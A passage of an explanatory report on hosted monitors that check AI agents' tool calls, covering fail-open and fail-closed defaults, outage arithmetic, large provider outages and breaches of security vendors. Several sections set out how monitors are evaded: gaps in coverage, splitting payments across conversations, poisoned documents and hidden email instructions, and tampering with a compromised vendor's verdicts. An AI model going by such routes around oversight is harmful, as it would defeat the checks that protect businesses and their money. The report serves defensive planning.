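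Many companies may never have considered whether an action should go ahead when the monitor does not answer. According to tianpan.co, the outcome usually depends on how a programmer happened to handle errors, and almost no team can say whether its system would allow or block the action. The blog has no survey to support this, but it is plausible because the setting has no visible effect until the monitor goes down.

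### Checks that stop without an outage

Some actions can also go unchecked while the monitor is answering. Copilot Studio consults an outside monitor only for agents that choose their own tools as they go, not for the older "classic" agents, which follow fixed scripts. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes spend their first turns in a read-only environment, where hooks don't run. AISIX doesn't screen files sent through its file-upload routes, and its usage records don't show that the check was missed.

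Sometimes the monitor can only observe actions, not block them. When a company connects Cisco's DefenseClaw to Cursor, DefenseClaw only observes until someone switches it to a mode in which it can act. Starting this way is sensible because the buyer can count false alarms before they interrupt anyone, but the buyer may forget to switch modes later.

A change at the supplier can have the same result. Microsoft warned customers of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, that rules they had set to "Block" would stop blocking on July 1, 2026, until customers redefined them under a new system. The notice also listed real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents among the features that customers would lose without a new licence, but elsewhere described the same protection as unchanged, with no action required. A customer that read only the second passage might not have known before July 1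 that it could lose this protection.

Unlike an outage, this gap produces no errors or alarms, so the buyer learns of it only by sending a test action that the monitor should block. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes the reverse problem in the company's own monitor, Defender. If the buyer hasn't connected a particular data link, Defender still blocks suspicious actions, but its alerts never reach the security team's portal.

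### How many calls go unanswered

A monitor that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 8.8 hours a year. If the agents make one million tool calls a day at an even rate, around 365,000 calls a year fall within those hours.

The unanswered calls might all come at once. At one million calls a day, a four-hour outage would affect about 167,000. If the agents fail open, all of those calls go ahead unchecked, and if the monitor would have stopped one in 10,000, about 17 harmful actions get through. If the agents fail closed, they block those 17 actions but also the other 167,000 or so calls, nearly all of which were ordinary work.

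Individual checks can also time out on days when the vendor reports no trouble. Suppose 0.1% of checks time out, independently of one another. A company that makes one million calls a day would then have 1,000 unanswered checks daily. If each task takes 50 calls, the chance that every check in a task gets an answer is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%. The other 4.9% of tasks, nearly 1,000 of the company's 20,000 a day, would contain at least one unanswered check.

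This second calculation matters more for a company that fails closed. If a single stopped call ends the task, a monitor that answers 999 times out of 1,000 causes one task in twenty to fail. The same timeouts are less serious for a company that fails open, because most of the affected tasks have one unchecked call and 49 checked ones, and a harmful call made at a random moment still has a 99.9% chance of being checked.

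Timeouts tend to come in clusters, but the 4.9% figure assumes that they are independent. According to tianpan.co, companies often give their monitors less computing capacity than the models they check, so a rush of traffic overwhelms the monitor first. When timeouts cluster, fewer tasks are affected, but each one loses more of its checks. In the four-hour outage, the equivalent of about 3,300 complete 50-call tasks would run with no checks.

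Failing closed also makes the agents depend on two services instead of one. If the agent platform and the monitor are each available 99.9% of the time and fail at different times, the agents can work 99.8% of the time, and their downtime doubles to about 17.5 hours a year. A fault in the link between the two can also stop work. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, another report on Cursor's forum, a user had set a hook to fail closed. The user's check was sound, but an apparent fault in Cursor sometimes kept the hook from starting, and the agent then couldn't run any commands, often for minutes at a time.

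Attackers can also cause or exploit failures. If a company fails open, an attacker gains by slowing the monitor, for instance by flooding it with requests, or by waiting for an outage. If it fails closed, an attacker can disrupt the business by disabling the monitor. An attacker may even be able to disrupt the business while the monitor is still working. tianpan.co describes research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, wrongly flag more than 97% of the requests that contained them. For the company's users, the result would be much like an outage.

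### Choosing by what can be undone

Neither default suits everything an agent does, even within one job. The wholesaler's agent reads invoices, writes notes in the ledger and pays suppliers. If the monitor goes down, stopping all three would leave the accounts department idle, and allowing all three would let payments go out unchecked.

A rough calculation helps to separate them. Let *p* be the chance that an unanswered call is one the monitor should have blocked, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *C* the cost of stopping a legitimate call. Failing closed is the cheaper choice when

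*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraudulent payment loses $4,800, and a held payment costs $2 of someone's time to check and release. If the monitor does not answer, letting the payment through costs $4.80 on average and holding it costs about $2, so the payment should wait. Now suppose attacks make one ledger note in 1,000 wrong, a wrong note costs $20 to find and correct, and holding a note also costs $2. Letting a note through costs two cents on average, so the agent should write it and leave the checking for later.

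The two results differ because a clerk can correct a note, whereas money sent to a fraudster is usually gone. *L* is small for actions the company can reverse, such as writing drafts or making entries in a system that keeps old versions. Emailing outsiders and deleting data without a backup are more like the payment. tianpan.co recommends much the same approach, in which the company chooses separately for each use of an agent, based on how much harm a missed block or a false outage would do.

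Some actions are harder to classify. If an agent changes the bank account number in a supplier's record, the number can be changed back in seconds, but that only helps before the next payment run. Reading a confidential file does no damage by itself, but it can't be undone, and the agent may reveal the contents in later messages. Microsoft's security researchers describe two scenarios in which their monitor, Defender, steps in at different points. In the first, an email to an invoice-handling agent contains hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents and send the results to the attacker. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never sees the material. In the second, an altered document leads an agent to read a sensitive file and then try to email its contents, and Defender blocks the email. Both blocks prevent the leak, which suggests that a reasonable arrangement during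 an outage is to let the agent keep reading but not send anything out.

Both *C* and *p* can change during an outage. Holding payments for ten minutes costs almost nothing, but after two days a supplier may stop delivering, so *C* rises. If attackers learn that the monitor is down, *p* rises too. A company that fails closed therefore needs to know how long it can do so, and it may want a backup monitor or a few simple rules of its own for longer outages.

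Not every product lets a buyer act on this reasoning. In Cursor, a company can attach a hook to commands that contact the internet and make only that hook fail closed. In Copilot Studio, the setting applies to an environment, a separate area for a group of agents. An agent that answers questions about holiday leave can go in an environment that fails open, and a payment agent in one that fails closed. But the wholesaler's single agent, which reads, writes and pays, gets one setting for all three. The company could split it into two agents and let only one of them pay. That is extra work for its developers, but it also means the agent that reads strangers' emails can no longer send money.

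### What one call cannot show

Even when a monitor answers within one second, the quality of its answer depends on the information it reads. In the email example, the suspicious address is among the values in the call, so a monitor with a rule against unknown outside addresses would catch it. If the attacker had instead left the BCC field empty and replaced the customer's address with a similar one at a common email provider, the call by itself would look like an ordinary email. The customer's real address appears in the earlier tool result. Copilot Studio includes that result in its message, so a vendor could compare the two addresses, but CrowdStrike's monitor doesn't read that part of the message.

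Vendors that use the same interface check different parts of the message. Palo Alto Networks says its service analyses user prompts for malicious intent. In the email example the user's prompt is harmless, so a monitor that checked only the prompt would have no grounds to block the action. CrowdStrike's service reads the values, which suits that attack better, but it would be less effective against a user who openly asks the agent for something forbidden in a call that looks normal. A buyer comparing the two should ask each vendor which fields its monitor uses to reach a verdict.

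Even the full message is incomplete. Copilot Studio sends recent chat and recent tool results, so the early steps of a long task may be missing, and Microsoft marks both fields as optional. The agent's stated reason is also optional, and it deserves caution because an agent fooled by a hidden instruction may sincerely give an innocent reason, as the agent does in the email example.

A series of calls is even harder to check, because each call reaches the vendor as a separate question, as the five $1,000 transfers in Forrester's example would. Each message carries a code identifying the conversation, so the vendor can keep its own record and add up the amounts. Microsoft describes Defender doing something similar when an attacker asks a public chatbot a series of questions to find out which tools it has, detecting the probing and blocking the tool calls that follow. Microsoft doesn't report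 how often this works. A record for each conversation would still miss an attacker who spread the transfers over five conversations or several agents. To catch that, the vendor would have to total the payments by supplier or account, and the buyer would have to tell it which totals matter.

The timing of the check creates another gap. Copilot Studio queries the external monitor before a tool runs, so the monitor does not inspect the tool's output through this interface until the agent proposes its next call. A poisoned document can therefore enter the conversation unnoticed, and the monitor can first respond when the agent tries to act on it. If the agent reveals confidential information in its reply to the user without calling another tool, Copilot Studio does not query the monitor, and only Copilot Studio's built-in protections apply.

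A Claude Code hook receives the tool's name and values and the location of the file that holds the conversation, but not the conversation itself. A program on the developer's computer can open that file, but a remote vendor cannot. To judge a command in context, the vendor would need its own software on the computer to send the conversation. Anthropic also warns that the file can lag behind the conversation, so it may lack the latest messages when the hook runs.

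Giving a monitor more context can make it block harmless requests. By default, AISIX checks the whole conversation each time, and coding agents resend the whole conversation with every request. If a developer once pasted a password into the chat, the check finds it again in each later request and blocks that request too, even if the new message is harmless. *Guardrail Behavior* describes a narrower setting that checks only the latest turn. This stops the repeated blocking, but the check can no longer connect a request with anything that happened earlier. AISIX still forwards the full conversation to the model under this setting.

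## How do outages at shared providers spread to their customers?

A vendor's customers share its servers, its detection rules and usually the cloud it rents. When one of these fails, the monitor can stop working for every customer at once. There seems to be no detailed public account yet of a large outage at an agent-monitoring vendor, so the best evidence comes from the post-mortems of bigger providers. In three outages between July 2024 and November 2025, a routine change at the provider, not an attack, caused a security or policy check to fail.

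### A rules file that crashed computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for intruders on its customers' computers. It installs a program called a sensor on each machine. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends small files of detection rules, which let it respond to new attack methods without releasing a new version. In July 2024, CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers could not delay them by staying on an older sensor version.

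On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file containing a rule that needed 21 values. The sensor supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), months of testing and use had not revealed the mismatch because every earlier rule accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor had never needed to read it. The program that checks new files before release was also written as if the sensor supplied 21 values.

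Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

CrowdStrike now releases rule files to one group of machines at a time, waiting between groups, and lets customers decide where and when to install them. A customer that waits is safer from a faulty file but goes longer without protection against the newest attacks.

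A similar mistake by the vendor of a hosted monitor would usually do less damage. The agents would get no verdicts, or wrong ones, but their computers would keep running, and the vendor could fix the fault on its own servers. The original case is closer to a fault in monitoring software that runs on the same machines as the agents.

### A policy check that failed worldwide

When a program sends a request to a Google Cloud service, a component called Service Control checks whether the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. This check must finish before the service acts on the request, like an inline check on an AI agent's tool call.

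*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. On May 29, 2025, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and rolled it out region by region. The gradual rollout didn't reveal the code's flaw because no policy used the code yet, so it never ran. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the system, which copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

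The failure also reached companies that may never have dealt with Google. Persona sells identity checks as a hosted service, so it is a fair comparison for a hosted monitor. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists its verifications, dashboard and API among the affected components. A blank field in Google's quota policy could therefore stop a company that relied on Persona from checking new customers.

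Customers also had trouble finding out what was wrong. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status system was down too. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so it also failed. Ventrata posted its first notice 42 minutes after the policy change, naming Google Cloud but describing its own systems as operational. Eighteen minutes later, it reported that the outage was disrupting its online orders and payments.

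Google promised to copy such data gradually in future. It also said it would rebuild Service Control to fail open.

### A bot detector with too long a file

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. About 20% of all websites use it, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers write rules that block requests based on that score. Of the systems discussed here, this is the most like a hosted agent monitor, because a model scores each request before it goes through, the customer sets the policy, and the vendor updates the detector every few minutes.

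Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of November 18, 2025 to a change in database permissions. The change caused duplicate entries in a file that lists the request features used by its bot-detection model. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 features, and the software that reads it crashed on machines throughout the network. ThousandEyes (2025), which measures internet services from outside, likewise found that the errors arose during the bot check.

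The database rebuilt the file every five minutes. At first, only some of the rebuilt files were correct, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product for telling people from bots, which was also down. Customers that wanted to turn off the broken check might therefore have been unable to do so.

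Some companies found other ways around Cloudflare. A company that bypasses its security provider gets its website back but loses the provider's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for those companies to ask afterwards, including who approved the emergency changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

On December 5 Cloudflare failed again, disrupting 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. The company had been strengthening its filter against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It exposed an old programming error when it turned off an internal testing tool that interfered with this work (Cloudflare, 2025). According to TechInformed, Anthropic's Claude.ai was among the services that became unavailable. An outage at a security provider can therefore take down the AI services behind it.

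Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) points out that in both cases a configuration change had reached the whole network within seconds. By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished a repair programme under which most such changes spread gradually and reverse automatically if errors rise. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some systems for different groups of customers, and tries changes on the free customers' copies first. The programme took a little over two quarters, and Cloudflare (2026) reports another outage on February 20, before the work was complete.

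CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released new software cautiously but sent rules and settings everywhere at once. Security firms have good reason to move fast, since attackers do. Quick protection for every customer is also one of the main reasons to outsource, but a faulty rule reaches every customer just as quickly. Vendors of agent monitoring will face the same pressure to send a new prompt injection rule to every customer immediately.

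### Dependencies that nobody listed

The outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on October 19 and 20, 2025 began in DNS, the directory that computers use to look up each other's addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two automatic programs that were updating the address list of a database service, DynamoDB, in northern Virginia. One was running late and wrote an outdated list over a newer one. The other then deleted the outdated list in a routine clean-up, which left the database working but without an address. Engineers had to restore the list by hand.

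Many other AWS services depend on the DynamoDB database. When it failed, the system that starts new virtual servers also stopped working, and it took hours to recover after the database came back. Servers already running kept running. When new servers started, their network settings arrived late, so an automatic health check marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

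The outage in Virginia also affected some customers in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, couldn't use one common type of login to run queries in any region. Redshift was looking up user groups through a service in northern Virginia, a dependency AWS describes as a defect. A buyer could therefore lose a monitor hosted in Frankfurt because of a failure in Virginia, even if the contract lists only German data centres and the vendor knows of no such connection.

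AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. It is also limiting how much capacity a health check can remove. Like failing open, this limit reduces the harm a mistaken check can do.

### Repair and recovery

Customers often had to wait much longer for service than the provider needed to fix the original fault.

| Outage | Time until the provider had fixed the original fault | Time until service had recovered |
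|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors were online ten days later |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes for Service Control in the slowest region |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14.5 hours, and over 28 hours for some Redshift customers |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |

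CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing them by hand.

At the other three providers, a surge of work during recovery caused further problems. At Google, all the copies of Service Control in a large region restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts slowed the dashboard again after engineers replaced the file. At AWS, the system that manages servers had such a large backlog that its tasks expired before it could finish them.

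A hosted monitor whose customers fail closed could run into the same problem. Suppose it goes down for three hours and the agents then resubmit every action they held. If the monitor can handle twice its normal traffic, it needs another three hours to clear the backlog while keeping up with new requests. If it can handle only a quarter more than normal, it needs twelve. Meanwhile, many of the waiting calls would exceed a one-second limit, and retries would lengthen the queue. A standard remedy, included in Google's report, is to make programs wait for a random and increasing time before each retry.

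### Wrong answers

A setting to fail open or fail closed is no help if the monitor replies on time and is wrong.

During a Cloudflare outage, websites using an older version of its software stayed up, but the bot check gave every request a score of zero. Customers with rules against bots therefore blocked large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During an AWS outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't start and the site shut out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

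In agent monitoring, a faulty rule might label every payment as fraud. The wholesaler's platform would stop the payments even if the wholesaler had chosen to fail open, because it would receive a valid "block" each time. Someone would notice within the hour. A rule that labelled every payment as safe could go unnoticed for weeks, because the payments would go through and nobody would complain.

The providers' own remedies could add to this risk. Google has promised a remedy for Service Control, and Cloudflare now uses the last working configuration when a new one is faulty. If that isn't available, Cloudflare's products fail open or closed depending on the product, and the bot check would fail open. In December 2025, Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers choose. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off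 between security and reliability. Failing open is sensible for a bot score, since one unchecked page view does little harm.

If a monitoring vendor copied Cloudflare's approach, its service might answer "allow" whenever its detector broke, even for a $4,800 payment. The buyer's platform would receive a normal verdict, so a setting to fail closed, which blocks actions when no verdict arrives, would never take effect. A buyer therefore needs to know what verdict the vendor sends when part of the monitor fails, as well as what its own platform does when no verdict comes.

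Using the last working configuration is safer but still carries some risk. Yesterday's detector misses only the newest tricks. But if the wholesaler blocked a suspicious account this morning, yesterday's policy would still let the agent pay it. Google had trouble with outdated information on July 18, 2025, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*. Someone disconnected the wrong switch, which cut off part of the system that controls a network. The network failed open, as designed, and kept running on its last known layout. When the layout changed, the network began to lose traffic.

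### How often providers cause serious incidents

These four outages are famous because they were so large, so they are poor evidence of how common such failures are. Better data come from an EU law that has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents since January 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 incidents in the first year. Firms traced 29% to a failure at a third party. They classed 51% as system failures and only 10% as cybersecurity incidents, though an incident could fall into more than one class.

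The authorities conclude that two thirds of the incidents caused no or only minor disruption to clients and transactions, though the share in their detailed figures is closer to 60%. Only about 1% of incidents affected more than a million transactions. The authorities suggest that firms often detected and contained the problems in time.

Firms reported an average of 0.18 major incidents each a year. About 29% of reported incidents began at third parties, so an average firm would have one of these about every 19 years. Banks reported about three times as many incidents as the average firm, partly because small banks in the same group often share systems and large suppliers. Each affected firm files its own report, so a single failure at a shared provider can appear dozens of times in the total. The share of separate failures that began at third parties is therefore probably below 29%.

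The authorities left out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified, because these had no final report in time. "Third party" covers other financial firms and infrastructure such as payment systems, as well as technology vendors. The report has no category for agent monitoring, so its figures can't be used to predict how often a hosted monitor will fail. They do suggest that a buyer should prepare for ordinary malfunctions at least as carefully as for attacks.

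### When sharing a cloud helps the buyer

When several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Failures that happen close together in time don't prove a common cause. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies all had technical trouble within about a week, but Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US administration saw no indication of a link.

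It might seem obvious that a buyer should keep its monitor on a different cloud from its agents. For a single buyer the arithmetic often favours the opposite. Suppose the agents and the monitor are each down 0.1% of the time, or 8.76 hours a year. What matters to a buyer that fails open is how long the agents work while the monitor is down. If the two fail independently, that is

8,760 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 8.75 hours a year

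If the agents and their monitor always fail together, outages never leave the agents running unmonitored. A buyer that stops its agents whenever the monitor is down (failing closed) also benefits, because its agents lose 8.76 hours of work a year instead of 17.5.

| How the agents and the monitor fail | Fail open: hours of unwatched work a year | Fail closed: hours of lost work a year |
|---|---|---|
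| Independently | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| Half of each one's downtime is shared | 4.4 | 13.1 |
| Always together | 0 | 8.76 |

Real outages seldom fit the last row. During the AWS failure, servers that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS couldn't start new ones. BTW Media notes that Google's outage also did not directly affect existing servers and streaming. An agent on a running server could have kept working while a monitor in the same cloud failed because the monitor needed a database lookup or extra servers for a busy hour. Sharing a cloud therefore reduces unwatched work, but the buyer can't easily calculate in advance by how much.

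The advantage also disappears if the second system is a backup for the first. Two independent monitors that are each down 0.1% of the time would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of their downtime comes from a cloud they share, that rises to about 53 minutes, roughly 100 times as long. A backup monitor from another vendor therefore adds much less protection than it appears to if both vendors rent from the same cloud. Takeovers can have a similar effect. If a customer chooses two small vendors, one company may own both a few years later and have merged their systems.

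### Many buyers on one monitor

If 1,000 companies each have their own monitor, and each monitor is down 0.1% of the time, then on average one company is unprotected at any moment. The chance that ten or more are unprotected at once is about one in nine million. If all 1,000 use the same hosted monitor, and it is down just as often, each company still loses 8.76 hours of monitoring a year, but they all lose it at the same time.

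No individual buyer is worse off on these figures, so none has much reason to pay for a different monitor. But customers as a group are worse off, because they all lose monitoring at once. An attacker who has prepared a prompt injection can see on the vendor's status page that the monitor is down and send the injection to every customer that fails open. Customers that fail closed all stop paying suppliers and answering orders at the same time, and many of those suppliers may be in the same position. All 1,000 customers call the vendor's support line, and any that have arranged a replacement monitor may be competing for the same one.

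An outage at a shared vendor can also remove two layers of protection at once. The wholesaler's agent checks a payment with its monitor before sending it, and the bank's agent may check the payment again before releasing the money. If each check is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, a payment has a one in a million chance of going through while both are down. If both checks rely on the same vendor and go down together, the chance is one in a thousand. Neither company is likely to know that they share a vendor, because companies seldom tell their customers or suppliers which security products they use.

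## What can an attacker reach by breaking into a monitoring vendor?

An attacker who takes control of a monitoring vendor can do more harm than an outage would, for instance by approving a fraudulent payment or blocking every customer's agents at once. The damage depends mostly on what the vendor can do in its customers' systems. A vendor that only answers "allow" or "block" can't send a customer's money by itself, but one whose software runs on the customer's servers with full privileges can do almost anything there.

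No public report seems to describe an attacker breaking into an agent monitoring vendor and misusing its verdicts. The evidence comes from related industries, such as backup services, server security software and remote management tools, where attackers have used powers that some monitoring vendors also hold.

### Five powers, from most to least dangerous

| Power | What an attacker could do with it | What the attacker would still need |
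|---|---|---|
| Running software on the buyer's machines | Copy passwords and files, install other programs, switch off the monitor | Nothing more, if the software has full privileges |
| Holding credentials for the buyer's accounts | Sign in as the vendor and do whatever the buyer has permitted | Nothing more, within those permissions |
| Changing rules or altering actions | Exempt one bank account from checks, or replace the payee in a payment | For an exemption, an agent that attempts the payment |
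| Deciding "allow" or "block" | Let harmful actions through, or stop every customer's agents | To do harm with "allow", an agent that attempts something harmful |
| Reading transcripts | Copy confidential data and learn how the company makes payments | Some other way in, to do more than copy |

If an attacker makes the vendor answer "allow" to every question, nothing changes at the wholesaler at first, because its agent goes on paying genuine invoices. To steal money, the attacker also has to email the wholesaler one invoice with a hidden instruction. The monitor then approves the payment, and the log shows an ordinary verdict. A careful attacker would force approval only for payments to a single account and leave the monitor otherwise working. The monitor would still block the wholesaler's routine test cases, so tests that would detect a broken monitor might miss the tampering.

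An attacker could stop every customer's agents with one change at the vendor and no further steps, even agents set to keep running when the monitor fails. Customers could disconnect the monitor and go back to work, but their agents would then run unchecked, which may be what the attacker wanted.

Only some platforms, such as Cursor, let a monitor change an agent's action or explain a refusal to the agent. An attacker who controlled such a monitor could rewrite a command without any prompt injection, or hide new instructions for the agent in the explanation.

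The wholesaler ranks transcripts last because it worries most about its money. A hospital or a law firm would rank them higher, since nobody can take back a copied conversation. Attackers can also use transcripts to do further damage, because developers sometimes paste passwords into chats with coding agents, and a thief can learn what to avoid from a record of which payments the monitor has blocked.

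### One credential, many customers

ConnectWise sells software mainly to IT service providers, the outside firms that run the technology of small and medium-sized companies. Its Cloud Backup product copies a company's email, files and Teams chats so that the provider can restore them later. To allow this, each company's administrator gives the backup application permission to read and write data without anyone signing in. In October 2026, attackers obtained ConnectWise's credential for the application. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the credential worked in every company that had given this permission.

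On October 15, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, attackers used a stolen ConnectWise backup credential to sign in to one customer's Microsoft 365 tenant after another, a few seconds apart. Huntress, a security firm that monitors smaller companies for intrusions, confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants. The customers had done nothing to cause the breach. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that ConnectWise kept the credential in its own Microsoft tenant and that signing in with it required no user, device or second login step.

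The full number of victims is still unclear. Huntress had reached its figure by the evening of October 16, and in November the headline of Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gave a much higher one. According to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state and found that it had tried to access more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft did not say how many attempts succeeded, and it noted that a successful sign-in doesn't prove theft. But in several customers' systems it found that the attackers had changed credentials and administrator roles, which would let them return later.

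Accounts also differ on when anyone noticed the breach. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) gives Wednesday, October 14, and *ConnectWise breach* (McCallion, 2026) gives October 16. Time zones may explain part of the gap. The earliest clearly hostile step in a customer's tenant came at 03:44 UTC on October 15, which was still Wednesday evening in Florida, where ConnectWise is based. ConnectWise shut the service down on October 17, two days after the main wave of sign-ins.

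When ConnectWise shut down Cloud Backup, it also suspended SaaS Security, its monitoring and alerting service, because the two were integrated. Customers of both therefore lost their alerts while an intruder might have been in their accounts. ConnectWise couldn't check those accounts for them. Its chief technology officer, David Raissipour, told Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, that the company couldn't see into customers' Microsoft 365 tenants, and that more than 2,300 service providers had lost the backup service. That service returned on October 28.

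Customers could disable the application and search their own accounts for credentials and administrator roles that the attackers might have added. Disabling the application was quick but did not remove anything they had added. Progressive Computing, a service provider in New York State, heard about the theft on October 16 and took several hours to establish that none of its customers had been harmed, according to Burke (2026), in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact In ConnectWise Cloud Backup*. To resume using the application, each tenant had to grant it access again, which Raissipour said took five to ten minutes, according to Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*. A provider with 200 clients would have needed between 17 and 33 hours to restore access for all of them.

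In May 2025 the American cyber security agency, CISA, had already warned of a similar case in its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025). It said that attackers may have obtained secrets that another backup company, Commvault, stored for its customers, and that these secrets gave access to the customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. CISA suspected a wider campaign against hosted services that hold elevated permissions.

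A monitor that only judges tool calls does not need the access of a backup service, which must read and write nearly everything. An attacker who stole the narrow permissions that CrowdStrike's monitor has in Copilot Studio would gain little. A monitoring vendor closely resembles ConnectWise when it asks for broader permissions, such as searching mailboxes for context or changing accounts in response to an attack.

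### A false security update

On November 2, 2026, an attacker placed malicious versions of cPGuard, a security suite for web hosting servers, in the update storage of its maker, OPSShield. For more than 70 minutes, customers' servers automatically installed them. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 servers ran the malicious update as root, the account with full privileges on a Linux computer. The update copied login keys, hashed passwords, database passwords and cloud storage keys, and installed a backdoor so the attacker could return.

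The attacker separately took the names, addresses and scrambled passwords of about 7,900 customers from OPSShield's billing server. OPSShield estimates that about ten hours passed between the first probe and the false update. Two days after the attack, it still didn't know how the attacker had obtained the key to its update storage.

OPSShield released a clean version that removes the hidden access, and customers received it through the same update channel as the attack. A customer that had reacted by turning off updates would therefore have kept the hidden access. No update can undo the copying of keys and passwords, so customers had to replace those themselves.

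A customer that waited before installing the update would have been unaffected, as with CrowdStrike's faulty rules file. Releasing updates in stages would also limit what an attacker can do in 70 minutes, unless the attacker can skip the stages.

The incident is relevant to monitoring software that runs on the buyer's machines, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian or a program that checks a coding agent's commands on a developer's laptop. It is much less relevant to a hosted monitor that connects through Copilot Studio. That kind of monitor installs nothing on the buyer's machines, so an attacker who broke into its vendor couldn't use this route to put a program on the buyer's servers.

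### Trivy and LiteLLM

Developers use Trivy, a free scanner from the security company Aqua Security, to find known weaknesses in their software. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI models, and some agent monitors sit in the same position. In March 2026, a break-in at Trivy's release system led to malicious versions of both. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the threat intelligence vendor SOCRadar, traces the attack to an access token stolen from Trivy in late February.

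Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19 attackers used the remaining access to publish a version of Trivy that collected passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. Five hours later they lost the token they had used, but more poisoned copies appeared on March 22. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically. On March 24 two poisoned releases of LiteLLM were online for about 40 minutes. Accounts differ on how the attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM. Engineers noticed only because a bug in the malicious code made their machines run out of memory.

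SOCRadar warns against reading the headline figure of more than 2,500 exposed companies as a count of victims. Analysts matched stolen files to organisations using clues such as machine names and programmers' email addresses. A match shows where a file probably came from, but not whether anyone used its contents. SOCRadar examined records covering 2,188 organisations and rates 56% of the matches as high-confidence. In 95% of cases, the collection had begun before the LiteLLM releases existed, so most of the exposure that people associate with LiteLLM must have come through Trivy.

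Far fewer cases of harm have been confirmed. CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy stage to get into a European Commission account at Amazon's cloud service and had taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. SOCRadar also saw a broker offering the campaign's stolen material for sale on Telegram. The public record doesn't show how many of the 2,500 companies lost anything as a result of the campaign.

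The hosted version of the gateway, LiteLLM Cloud, was not affected, because its operators had fixed in advance which version of each component it used and so it never downloaded the poisoned releases. The companies at risk were those that installed LiteLLM themselves and let their systems fetch the latest version. Some did not know they had installed it, because other tools for building agents install it automatically. A company that builds its own monitor from free components takes on this risk. Outsourcing would have moved the risk to a vendor that, in this case, handled it better.

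### Kaseya and Cloud Hopper

Remote management tools let an IT service provider install software on hundreds of customers' computers from one screen. On July 2, 2021, the ransomware group REvil exploited flaws in one such tool, Kaseya's VSA. It attacked copies that service providers ran on their own servers, then used them to lock the files of the providers' customers. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 of its own customers and up to 1,500 businesses that they served. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because the company that maintained its tills used VSA. Kaseya also took its hosted version offline for more than a week as a precaution, although the attackers had not broken into it.

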